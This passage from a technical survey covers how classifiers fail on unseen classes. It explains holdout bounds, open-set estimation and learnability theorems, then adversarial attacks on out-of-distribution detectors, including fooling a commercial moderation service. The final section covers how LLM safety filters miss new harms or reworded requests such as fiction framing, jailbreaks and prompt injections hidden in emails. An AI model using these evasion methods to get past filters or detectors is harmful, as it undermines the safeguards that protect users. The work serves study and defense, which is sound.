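A developer can get data on unseen classes by leaving some classes out of training and testing the model on them. Suppose the developer holds out 20 classes, drawn at random from all those the classifier might be used on, and counts a class as failing if the model gets more than half of its photos wrong. If a share p of all classes would fail, the chance that none of the 20 fails is (1 − p)²⁰. This chance is 5% when p is 13.9%, so if none of the 20 fails, the 95% upper bound on the share of failing classes is about 14%.

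The number of photos per class doesn't appear in this calculation. A thousand photos of each class would give 20,000 test photos, but they would still cover only 20 classes. With more fox photos, the developer can tell more reliably whether the model fails on foxes, but learns nothing about badgers. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 held-out classes without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. One failure among the 20 classes raises the bound to about 22%.

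The bound is also on the share of classes that fail, not the share of inputs. If the failing 14% of classes include the most common ones, they could account for most of the unseen-class inputs the classifier receives in use.

Drawing classes at random also lets us predict accuracy on a longer list of classes. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, consider a face recognition system that a lab develops on a small database and a client uses on a larger one. For a given photo, let v be the share of all possible people who get a lower score than the right person. On a list of k people, the system picks the right person if the k − 1 others, drawn at random, all score lower, which happens with probability v^(k−1). The expected accuracy is the average of this probability over all photos.

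If v is 0.99 for every photo, accuracy is 91% with 10 people on the list and 37% with 100. If v is 1 for 91% of the photos and 0 for the rest, accuracy is 91% on both lists. So accuracy with 10 people can't predict accuracy with 100. Zheng and colleagues therefore estimate how v varies from photo to photo, using the rank of the right person on each one. Their method requires that a class's score not depend on which other classes are on the list. That holds for a system that compares faces using fixed features, but not for an ordinary neural classifier, which learns all its outputs together.

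### Why the draw is rarely random

All of these calculations assume that the held-out classes are a random sample of the classes that will appear in use. Zheng and colleagues call this assumption only an approximation, because people usually choose the classes at least partly by hand. For the image collection Caltech-256, for example, students proposed keywords and the organizers gathered matching pictures from the web.

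Developers often choose training classes because examples are easy to get. In *Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning*, Slavutsky and Benjamini (2023) analyze what happens when the new classes are of a different kind. In their example, each person is a class, and 80% of the people in the training data are blond, compared with 10% of the people the system is later used on. In their mathematical model, some features are good for telling blond people apart and others are good for telling dark-haired people apart. They prove that, when the two groups of features are similar in size, training gives more weight to the features that work for the majority. If the developer holds out people from the same collection for testing, most of them will be blond too, so the test results will be good even though performance will drop in use.

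Even a truly random draw can easily miss the near classes. Suppose 1,000 species could appear in a classifier's images, and it fails only on the five that closely resemble its training species. A random draw of 20 species has about a 10% chance of including any of those five. The 14% bound is correct, since the classifier fails on only 0.5% of species, but it could still fail often in use if those five live near the camera.

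Rare classes are a problem because a developer can only hold out classes for which examples exist. The held-out classes can't include a species that nobody has photographed or a disease that has not yet appeared. The share of classes that fail is also almost irrelevant when there is an attacker, because even if only 1% of classes fail, an attacker who finds one of them can draw every input from it.

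### Estimating how often new classes will appear

The share u is easier to estimate than the error on unseen classes, because the classes that have appeared only once give a clue to it. Suppose a camera trap has taken 20 pictures:

| Species | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Deer | 9 |
| Fox | 6 |
| Badger | 3 |
| Otter | 1 |
| Lynx | 1 |

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next picture shows a new species is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of pictures. Here it is 2/20, or 10%. If we remove one picture at random, its species is missing from the other 19 only if the picture was the otter or the lynx, which has probability 2/20. The estimate works because the next picture is in nearly the same position as the removed one, provided that the pictures are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

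*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to repair prediction sets, which are lists of plausible labels for one input. Conformal prediction builds these lists to contain the right label at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. The usual guarantee assumes that every label is known. If the lists include only labels seen so far, they miss every new one, so the share that contain the right label is at most 1 minus the chance of a new label. In one of the paper's examples, the next label has a 50% chance of being new after 100 observations, so the lists contain the right label at most 50% of the time instead of the intended 90%.

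Their remedy is a "joker" that stands for all new labels. It goes on the list unless there is enough evidence that the label isn't new. One version ignores the pictures and measures that evidence as (number of classes seen once + 1) / (number of examples + 1), which is 3/21 or 14% for the camera. If the developer tolerates a 5% risk of wrongly leaving the joker out, 14% is too high and every list includes the joker. A second version compares the new picture with those of the otter and the lynx, the best available stand-ins for a new species. If the new picture looks more typical of the common species than either of those does, the measure falls to 1/21, or 4.8%, and the list can omit the joker.

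These estimates need data in which the classes appear in their natural proportions. If a developer collected 100 pictures of each species, no species appears just once and the estimate is zero, however many species are missing. Exchangeability also fails if the pictures all come from one season and the classifier is used in the next. Even when exchangeability holds, the estimate gives only the combined frequency of all new classes, not what they look like or whether any is dangerous.

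### When a detector can be learned from training classes alone

No test on the training classes can measure the error on unseen ones, so a method with a guarantee would help. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when one can exist. In their setting, a learner gets examples of the training classes only and must choose, from a fixed set of rules, one that labels inputs from those classes correctly and answers "unknown" for all others. The problem is learnable if the chosen rule's total error approaches that of the best rule in the set as training examples accumulate, at a rate that holds for every combination of training and unseen classes under consideration.

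They split the total error in the same way as above and mainly study learners that must succeed for every value of u. A necessary condition is then

lowest total error = (1 − u) × (lowest error on training classes) + u × (lowest error on unseen classes)

The left side uses one rule for both kinds of input, while the right side uses the best rule for each. The condition is necessary because the training data don't depend on u, so the learner has to produce the same rule whether u is 0 or 99%. At u = 0 only the training classes count toward the error, and at u = 99% almost only the unseen classes do. A single rule must therefore come arbitrarily close to the lowest error on both the training classes and the unseen ones.

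Overlap between the classes breaks this condition. Suppose the model has trained only on dogs, u is 50%, and a fifth of dog photos are indistinguishable from a fifth of fox photos. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors on dogs, and one that rejects everything makes none on foxes, so the right side of the equation is zero. But any single rule must accept or reject the ambiguous photos, and either choice gives a total error of at least 10%, no matter how many dog photos the model trains on.

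The first impossibility theorem follows from this argument. If the unseen classes can be anything at all, detection isn't learnable, except in the trivial case where all the available rules reject the same inputs. The second theorem covers the case where no input could belong to both a training class and an unseen one. Detection is still not learnable if each input is rejected by at least one rule, there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept, and the set of rules has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexibly rules can divide up inputs. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, which guarantees that learning is possible in ordinary classification, but not here. Fang and colleagues proved similar theorems for AUROC.

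They also show that if the unseen classes don't overlap with the training classes, a large enough network of fully connected layers can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photos meet this condition, but even at 32 by 32 pixels there are 256³⁰⁷² possible color photos, a number with 7,399 digits. In the worst case, the learner would have to see nearly every photo that the training classes can produce. Detection is also learnable, with suitable rules, if all unseen classes lie at least some fixed distance from the training classes and the inputs stay within a bounded region. They regard the question as open for near classes, which may overlap with the training classes.

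*GradPCA* (2025) includes a similar, shorter theorem. For any detector and any set of training classes, there is some distribution of unseen inputs on which the detector does no better than random guessing. This happens, for example, when an unseen class looks exactly like the training classes.

### Guarantees that depend on the classes

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached more favorable conclusions by relaxing the definition. Uniform learnability means that, for a chosen accuracy and confidence, one number of training examples is enough for every case under consideration. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner still stops at some point with an accurate rule, but the number of examples it needs depends on the case and has no upper limit. These are their results:

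| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size between training and unseen classes | Yes | Only with a size limit on the training region |
| No overlap, and smooth density for either the training or the unseen inputs | Yes | Only with a size limit on the training region |
| No overlap, and a convex training region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
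| No overlap, a convex training region, and training inputs with a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The "size limit" is a known maximum distance between any two training-class inputs. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A distribution with a density can't put positive probability on a single point or on the region's edge. "Smooth" means the density can't change faster than a known rate.

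The second row has the simplest learner. If every unseen input is more than a distance τ from every possible training-class input, the learner can safely accept everything within τ of a training example. These zones never contain an unseen input, and they cover more of the training classes as examples accumulate. Fresh training-class examples show how much is still uncovered, which determines when the learner can stop. But the wider the training classes spread, the more zones it takes to cover them. Without a limit on their spread, no fixed number of examples is always enough, so the problem is only non-uniformly learnable.

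If unseen classes don't overlap the training classes but can be arbitrarily close to them, even this weaker guarantee is impossible. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the training inputs fill the whole range evenly. The learner eventually has to stop and accept numbers it hasn't seen, or it would reject nearly everything. Now suppose the training inputs come from a huge but finite set of points, with unseen classes in the spaces between them. If the points are dense enough, the learner will almost certainly get the same kind of sample, stop just as early and accept most of the unseen inputs.

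Garov and Chaudhuri also assume that the learner knows u. This doesn't change what is learnable if some rule could make no errors, as in every row of the table. But when there is overlap, knowing u can make learning possible where Fang and colleagues' stricter definition rules it out.

These theorems are consistent with the AUROCs of about 0.9 that detection scores reach on benchmarks. An impossibility theorem covers the worst case in a family of unseen classes, and benchmark classes may be much easier. The positive theorems depend on facts about the unseen classes, such as the size of the gap, that no amount of training-class data can confirm. A gap between photos isn't enough if the detector works on a network's features, because the features can still overlap, as those of dogs and cats did in the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks.

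### What unlabeled data from use can add

Once a classifier is in use, its developer can collect the inputs it receives, usually without labels. If the training classes still look the same, these inputs are a mixture of a known distribution and an unknown one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, recover the unknown part by subtraction:

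u × (distribution of unseen classes) = (distribution of all inputs in use) − (1 − u) × (distribution of training classes)

With a value for u, this is enough to estimate a classifier's total error, or to train it to recognize the new classes as one group, without any labeled examples of them. But u is hard to find. Suppose the animals in a camera's training classes are 60% small and 40% medium-sized, while those it photographs in use are 54% small, 36% medium-sized and 10% large. These figures fit a u of 10% exactly, with the training classes accounting for all the small and medium-sized animals, and every animal from an unseen class being large. They fit a u of 20% just as well. The training classes would then supply 48% small and 32% medium-sized, and the unseen classes would supply the remaining 6% small, 4% medium-sized and 10% large.

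*Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows with a few lines of algebra that this ambiguity is general. One can always reduce the shares of the known classes by the same factor and attribute the difference to a new class that partly looks like them. In the camera example, the training classes include no large animals, so the data prove that u is at least 10% but set no upper limit on it.

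An upper limit requires an assumption about what the new class doesn't look like. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, worked out which assumptions are enough when known classes may become more or less common but keep the same appearance. They group all the new classes into one. A necessary condition is that some region of inputs contains no examples of the new class, and that the known classes have distinct enough patterns within it that none is a weighted sum of the others. This isn't sufficient, because two such regions can lead to different answers. Either of two stronger conditions is:

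- **Strong positivity:** each known class has some inputs that could belong to no other class, known or new.
- **Separability:** the new class never overlaps with any known class, and the known classes have distinct patterns.

Strong positivity makes the calculation simple. Suppose 20% of cat photos are unmistakably cats and 30% of dog photos are unmistakably dogs. If 8% of the photos in use are unmistakably cats, then cats make up 8/20 = 40% of those photos. If 15% are unmistakably dogs, then dogs make up 15/30 = 50%. The remaining 10% must belong to new classes.

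With many known classes, the errors in these separate estimates add up, and Garg and colleagues found that the estimated share of the new class can be far too low. Their method first estimates the known classes' shares relative to one another. It then combines those classes into one group in those proportions and estimates the group's total share. On seven datasets of images, text and biological data, it improved accuracy by 10% to 25% over earlier methods for adapting a classifier to new classes.

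Liu and colleagues object that these conditions are hard to guarantee and that many common distributions violate them. Bell curves, for instance, never quite reach zero, so two of them always overlap. Their alternative allows overlap but assumes that the distribution of every class, including the new one, has the form

(distribution of a reference class) × exp(a + b · φ(x))

where φ(x) can be the features from a pre-trained network, and a and b are numbers to estimate for each class. Under mild further conditions, this makes u identifiable and gives a confidence interval for it. The cost is an assumption about the shape of a class for which the developer has no labeled examples.

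All these methods fail if known classes change in appearance, because the subtraction then counts the change as a new class. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) proved in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* that strong positivity is not enough in that case. For any algorithm, some distributions satisfy strong positivity and allow a perfect classifier, yet give the algorithm an expected error of at least 50%. It is enough to assume that new and known classes don't overlap and that, after deployment, inputs from known classes stay within the range of the training data, since any input outside that range must then be new. A hospital that starts receiving tissue slides from another region might meet these assumptions, but a wildlife camera that switches to infrared at night would not, because a deer in infrared would count as a new species.

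Without such an assumption, even unlimited unlabeled data aren't enough. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* for prediction sets that must include the right label at a required rate for each class separately. Suppose a camera takes many blurry pictures of animals that might be either lynxes or dogs. The pictures are the same in either case, so a method without labels has to treat both cases alike. To meet the required rate in case the animals are lynxes, it must include "lynx" in the prediction sets for most of the blurry pictures, which makes those sets needlessly large if the animals are dogs.

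The direct solution is to label some inputs from actual use. If the classifier gets 6% of a random sample of 500 wrong, its total error is roughly 4% to 8%. This estimate requires no assumption about how familiar or new classes look. Reliable figures for each class take many more labels. Han and colleagues' procedure gives each input a list of possible labels. A developer who wants the list to include the right label 90% of the time for each of 20 classes, with 95% confidence in all 20 at once, needs at least 64 labeled examples per class. If a class has fewer, the procedure puts its label on every list so that it is never left off. Halving the permitted error in the thresholds that decide which labels go on a list takes about four times as many examples. If a species appears in one picture out of a thousand, finding 64 examples means labeling about 64,000 randomly chosen pictures.

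## Attackers who choose inputs from outside the training classes

A random sample of inputs gives a fair estimate of a classifier's error only if later inputs resemble it. An attacker picks inputs because the classifier fails on them, and can also alter each one to make failure more likely. Small alterations defeat most detection scores on ordinary networks. Training can make a network more resistant, but such training on some classes only partly protects the others.

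### Adversarial examples and the usual test

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a classifier's output. Small changes can have large effects because an image contains many numbers and the attacker can coordinate the changes. A 32-by-32-pixel color photo has 3,072 brightness values, each from 0 to 255. Suppose changing any one of them by 1 moves the difference between the dog and cat logits by 0.001, up or down depending on the direction of the change. If every value changes by 8 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the difference typically moves by about 0.4. If an attacker chooses each direction to favor "dog", the difference moves by 8 × 3,072 × 0.001, or about 25, although the photo looks almost the same.

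An attacker with full access to the network can compute these directions from the gradient of the logits with respect to the pixels. A one-step attack computes them once. An iterative attack takes many small steps, recomputes the directions after each one and keeps every pixel value within a fixed distance of its original value. Most of the results below assume full access, which is the hardest case for the defender.

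The usual robustness test takes images from the training classes, lets an attack change each brightness value by up to 8, and counts how many images the classifier still labels correctly. Each value can take at most 17 of its 256 levels, so even with 10,000 test images, the test covers at most one in 10³⁶¹⁴ of the possible 32-by-32 colour images. Most of the rest look like random noise, but they include practically every photo of an unseen class, and an attacker can start from any of them.

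### What the attacker may want

Attacks that involve unseen classes have three different aims:

| Aim | Input the attacker alters | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen label | Unseen class | Share of inputs that get the chosen label |
| False familiarity | Unseen class | Share that the detector accepts, or AUROC |
| False novelty | Training class | Share that the detector rejects, or AUROC |

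A classifier gives a photo from a novel class a wrong label even without an attack, but an attacker can control which label it gets. For example, an attacker could make a road-sign classifier label a company logo as a stop sign. An attacker who only needs to get past a detector just has to make a novel input look familiar (false familiarity). Attackers can also make ordinary inputs look novel (false novelty), so that the system rejects them, which can leave reviewers with more inputs than they can handle.

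Under attack, AUROC can fall far below 0.5, which means the detector usually scores unseen-class inputs as more familiar than training-class ones. Reversing the score wouldn't solve the problem, because the detector would then fail on unaltered inputs.

### Attacks that start from unseen classes

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, tested 11 networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They took images from outside each network's training classes, including photos from other collections, digits and random noise, and tried to alter each one so that the network would give it a chosen label. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified the unaltered images with an average confidence of 53%. After the attack, it gave the chosen label to all the altered ImageNet photos, with confidence close to 100%.

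The attacks also got past ODIN, a detector based on the maximum softmax probability, which had caught at least 78% of the unaltered images in every collection. With changes of up to 8, it missed between 69% and 82% of the altered photos and digits, and with changes of up to 16, it missed over 97%. A second detector, which trains the network to be unsure about artificial outliers, missed fewer than half of the altered photos even at the larger limit. The researchers suspect that this network's gradients give the attack little useful information, so a different kind of attack might do better.

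Their most important result concerns a CIFAR-10 network that had gone through adversarial training on slightly altered images. They attacked it from different starting images, with changes of up to 8. The table gives the share of images that got the attacker's chosen label, which was either picked at random or the one the network considered least likely:

| Starting images | Random label | Least likely label |
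|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (training classes) | 22.9% | 5.1% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 4.9% |
| Internet photos | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| VOC12 (another photo collection) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Random noise | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| MNIST digits | 5.1% | 0.0% |

Testing with only CIFAR-10 images would have put the attacker's success rate at 23%, but starting from noise raises it to 88%. The attacker still can't produce every label at will. A random choice among the nine other labels picks the least likely one only a ninth of the time, so the noise results are consistent with an attack that can produce nearly every label except that one. Digits were a worse starting point for the attacker than the training classes, so an unseen class isn't always easier to exploit.

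Even a mathematical guarantee can leave a classifier open to these attacks. One MNIST network had a proven limit on errors for digits altered by up to a tenth of the brightness range. Attacks of that size succeeded on 0.6% of digits but on 72.1% of ImageNet pictures, which the guarantee didn't cover.

The researchers also attacked a commercial content-moderation service using only the scores it returned. They started from 30 harmless images, including digits and noise, and altered them until the service classified every one as explicit, gory, suggestive or drug-related. This took about 3,000 queries on average. Someone could use such images to flood human moderators with false alarms.

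As a defense, Sehwag and colleagues added a "background" output for everything outside the training classes and trained it on both ordinary and attacked outliers. With 5,000 ImageNet pictures as outliers, the success rate of attacks from other ImageNet pictures fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. With outliers from VOC12 instead, it fell to 15.8%, about twice as high. VOC12 and ImageNet are both collections of everyday photos, so the gap could be wider when the outliers are less similar to the attacker's images. Accuracy on the training classes dropped by at most 1 point with one set of outliers and 3.1 points with four. The researchers call robustness against all outside inputs the key unsolved problem.

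### Attacks on familiarity scores

Dietterich and Guyer, who proposed the familiarity hypothesis, predicted that an attacker could easily hide a new class by raising one logit. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on a network trained on 20 classes of small ImageNet photos, with 180 other classes as novel ones. Without an attack, the maximum logit separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.83. Under attack, the AUROC fell to these values:

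| | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| False familiarity | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| False novelty | 0.34 | 0.06 |

In these tests, the attacker knew which images were novel and altered only those that would help the attack. The researchers also tried altering every image in the same way, without using that knowledge. Raising the logits lowered the AUROC only slightly, because the scores of familiar and novel images both rose. Lowering the logits reduced the AUROC more, because the scores of familiar images fell further than those of novel images.

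The first of these results is still a problem for a detector in use, because developers normally set a fixed threshold using unaltered images. The attack that raised all the scores could push the median score of the altered images above the 99th percentile of the original scores, so at least half of the altered images would pass almost any threshold set this way. AUROC does not show this failure because it measures only how the scores are ranked.

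False novelty was harder to produce, and no attack pushed the median below the 1st percentile of the original scores. An attacker only needs to raise one logit to make a fox look familiar, but has to lower every logit that could become the highest to make a dog look unfamiliar. The study covers one network design and one dataset, so the exact numbers may not hold for others.

### Attacks from a model with different classes

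Keeping a model's internals and training data secret protects it less than one might expect. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021), Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues computed attacks on one network and used them against another that shared no classes with it. They grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones, such as birds and big cats, then trained the attacker's networks on 15 of these and the target networks on the other 15.

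The attacker first needs to know which of its classes correspond to which of the target's. The researchers showed the target some photos of the attacker's classes and recorded its labels. Most of the labels made intuitive sense, as expected, because networks tend to label unseen classes like similar training examples. If the target tends to label lizards as snakes, the attacker may get it to label a photo "snake" by making the photo's features resemble a lizard's in the attacker's own network.

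They altered photos that the target had labeled correctly, with changes of up to 16, and averaged the results over six target networks:

| Label the attacker wants | Stand-in class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Spaniel | 69.2% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 56.5% |
| Beetle | Spider | 5.7% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 2.1% |

For comparison, they put some of the best success rates between ImageNet networks with the same classes at about 50%. When they divided the classes into two less similar groups, the best rate fell to 44.8%.

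The attack depends on features that the networks share. When the researchers altered photos to change the attacker's output layer instead of its features, success for large vehicles through small ones fell from 65.3% to 6.2%. The target often labeled boats as large vehicles, yet the table shows that the attack through boats almost always failed, so correspondence alone isn't enough. An attacker can therefore expect to reach some labels, but can't be sure of reaching any particular one. The success rate also depended on the photo. For the snake label, it was 84% with photos of monkeys and 32% with photos of clothing.

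### Does robustness extend to unseen classes?

In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) first trained networks on a small example of points in a plane, with two regions for known classes and two for outliers. Adversarial training on only the known classes or only the outliers protected just the group it was applied to, while adversarial training on both protected both.

Their experiments on images give a less clear-cut answer. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, tested them on six collections of unseen classes and allowed changes of up to 8. These are the average AUROCs for four of the methods:

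| Training | No attack | Training classes attacked | Unseen classes attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, no attacks | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attacks on outliers only (ATOM) | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Attacks on training classes only (TRADES) | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Attacks on both (HALO) | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

In the TRADES row, attacks on unseen classes lower the AUROC only from 0.72 to 0.60, although the network never trained on outliers. Some robustness therefore carries over from the training classes, contrary to what the example with points in a plane suggests, but the detector was already poor without attacks. ATOM shows little transfer in the other direction. Its network trained against attacks on outliers but failed almost completely when the attacker altered familiar images.

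HALO's advantage comes from a loss that covers both groups:

loss = [cross-entropy + β × D] on training classes + η × [distance from equal probabilities + β × D] on outliers

D measures how much an attack can change the network's output probabilities, and the developer chooses the weights β and η. Another term reduces the drop in accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, trained small classifiers without robust training to tell drones from birds and airliners, then tested them on other things that aren't drones, such as airships and jeeps. A strong attack, which could change each pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range, brought nearly every model close to random guessing on seen and unseen classes alike. An attack with a limit closer to the usual one had only a mild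 effect. The study therefore shows no special weakness on unseen classes, but it provides little evidence about whether robust training would carry over to them.

Attack types left out of training pose a similar problem. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues introduced ImageNet-UA, a test with six attacks that developers agree not to train on. Some add artificial fog or snow, and another bends the image. They trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each network against one of eight attacks. A score of 100 means a network is about as robust to an attack as networks trained against that attack.

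Training against pixel changes of up to 4 raised the score for that kind of attack from 7 to 72, and the average for the six other attacks from 14 to 42. Raising the limit to 16 increased the first score to 89 but lowered the average for the others to 38. A developer who tested only the attack used in training would have missed that drop.

### How well the best defenses work

HALO's results are among the strongest for retrained networks, but its averages include some easy classes. When the unseen images came from CIFAR-100, whose photos closely resemble CIFAR-10's, its AUROC was 0.83 without an attack and about 0.67 when the attacker altered one group of images. When the attacker altered both groups, the AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

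Retraining takes a lot of computation, so *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduces ROSS, which works on an existing network. ROSS makes 25 copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and computes a detection score for every copy. It takes the median of these scores and adds a bonus if the median is high and the scores vary little, because scores for familiar images should be more stable.

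These are its AUROCs on the same six unseen collections, beside those of the maximum softmax probability, for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network:

| Largest change | Images attacked | Maximum softmax probability | Best version of ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Training classes | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 2 | Unseen classes | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 8 | Training classes | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 8 | Unseen classes | 0.04 | 0.59 |

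ROSS improves greatly on the plain score, but at the larger limit it is well below HALO's 0.78 and 0.80. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, ROSS fell below 0.5 at that limit. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that adversarially trained defenses may do better against strong attacks.

Its robustness also lowers its AUROC on ordinary images. In one version, a little noise gave an AUROC of 0.91 without an attack but 0.19 when the attacker altered unseen-class images by up to 8. The amount the researchers chose gave 0.85 without an attack and 0.54 with one, and still more noise gave 0.59 and 0.50.

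Most of these tests attack the underlying score rather than ROSS. Stoica and colleagues also tried attacking ROSS directly, but this was slightly weaker than the standard attack. They tested it with only five noisy copies and changes of up to 4, so the result doesn't rule out a better attack.

Good performance on ordinary images doesn't predict robustness to attack. *RODEO* (2025) reports that the average detection performance of an earlier method built on CLIP fell from 86.5% to 0.3% under attack. RODEO's own method, which trains on attacked outliers, fell from 83.7% to 63.5%. Results also depend on the choice of attack. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for reporting only one type of attack, and averages its own results over five attacks and a test with no attack.

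The best defenses now keep much of their ability to detect classes clearly unlike the training classes when an attacker slightly alters one group of images. They offer little protection for classes similar to the training classes, and most of the evidence comes from small photos.

### What certified guarantees cover

All these figures come from particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. A certified defense instead gives a proven limit that holds for every alteration up to a given size. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) proves such a limit on the classifier's confidence on images from unseen classes. It uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each unit in the network can take under these alterations.

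Suppose a tiny cat-dog network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. If a hidden unit computes h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), h lies between 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. If the cat logit minus the dog logit is 2h − 1, this difference is between −0.2 and 1.0. The probability of "cat" is therefore at most 73%, and that of "dog" at most 55%. A detector that accepts only inputs with at least 90% confidence will reject every version of this input that the attacker can make.

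During training, Bitterwolf and colleagues lowered this upper limit for a set of outliers. The resulting network also had useful limits on unseen images from other collections, with little loss of accuracy. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines an ordinary classifier with a separate certified network that only distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar inputs. This combination also prevents confidence from approaching 100% far from the training data, as it can in ordinary ReLU networks. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) provide certificates for any type of network without retraining it. Their certificates cover alterations up to a given overall size, instead of limiting the change in each pixel.

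Such a certificate covers only the neighborhood of one image. A developer can compute certificates for a thousand fox photos without showing that the next fox photo will also have a low limit. If the network labels an unaltered fox photo as a dog with 99% confidence, there is no low limit to certify for that photo, and the attacker can use it as it is.

The proven limits are also loose for larger alterations. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) notes that certified defenses can't compete with adversarially trained ones at the usual alteration limit of 8.

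Other certificates cover only one kind of error. The method in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) rejects every adversarial example up to a given size, but it also rejects some unaltered inputs. An earlier system guarantees that everything it flags is adversarial, but it misses some attacks. Both certificates concern alterations, so neither guarantees catching an unaltered image from a new class.

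*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows how much a one-sided guarantee can leave out. Its detector keeps updating itself from the inputs it receives, and a certificate limits its false alarms whatever unseen-class inputs an attacker sends. In a test of the certificate, the attacker moved the features of these inputs part of the way towards those of familiar ones:

| Distance moved | False alarms | Unseen-class inputs detected |
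|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| A quarter of the way | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| Halfway | 4.5% | 4.1% |

The certificate remained valid throughout and false alarms became slightly rarer, but the detector went from catching most unseen-class inputs to missing nearly all of them.

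## Safety filters for language models and kinds of harm missing from training

A safety filter is a classifier that reads each request to a language model and either blocks it or passes it on. Many filters also check the model's reply before the user sees it. Some are small text classifiers, and others are language models with billions of parameters, fine-tuned to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Developers train them on labeled requests, which can't cover every kind of harm that users will ask about.

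Most of these filters have only two outputs, "safe" and "unsafe", and both have plenty of training examples. A kind of harm that is missing from training resembles an absent class, but it shares the "unsafe" output with harms that do have examples. Those examples keep raising the "unsafe" logit, so training doesn't push it steadily down as it does the logit of an absent class with its own output. A filter trained on violent and hateful requests but never on copyright violations can therefore still correctly label a request for pirated films "unsafe".

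The filter can still miss a new kind of harm, because it can recognize one only if it shares features with the harms in the training data. Suppose the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit is 4 × violence + 4 × hate − 2, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. A violent request gets a difference of 2, or an 88% probability of being unsafe. A request for pirated films has neither feature, so it gets −2, or 12%, the same as a request for a soup recipe. If the filter had also learned a feature for wanting to avoid getting caught, it might flag the request for pirated films too.

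In an example from *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a user asks how to live rent-free in an abandoned ski lodge without anyone noticing. The request is labelled as criminal planning in the test set, but Google's ShieldGemma-9B, trained on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, didn't flag it.

A filter can also miss a familiar harm in an unfamiliar form. Someone who wants instructions for a bomb can ask directly, ask for a scene in which a character explains them, or hide the request in an email that the model will process. A change in form is a covariate shift, while a new kind of harm is a semantic shift. The two are hard to separate because many public datasets each contain one kind of harm in one format.

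### Leaving out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much a classifier's results depend on having training examples from the same datasets as the test. Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The study combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. Some of the malicious prompts are plain requests for harmful content. Others are jailbreaks, which are meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, or attempts to extract a secret such as a password. The rest are mostly prompt injections, which are meant to replace a model's instructions. Indirect injections hide the new instructions in emails, code or other data that the model handles.

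Fomin runs each prompt through a language model, usually Llama-3.1-8B, and records the 4,096 activations in its last layer at the end of the user's message. A linear classifier uses these activations as features and computes one weighted sum of them.

In ordinary cross-validation, Fomin splits the combined data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so each dataset supplies both training and test prompts. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the classifier trains on all the datasets except one and is then tested on that one. The AUROC here compares malicious prompts with benign ones:

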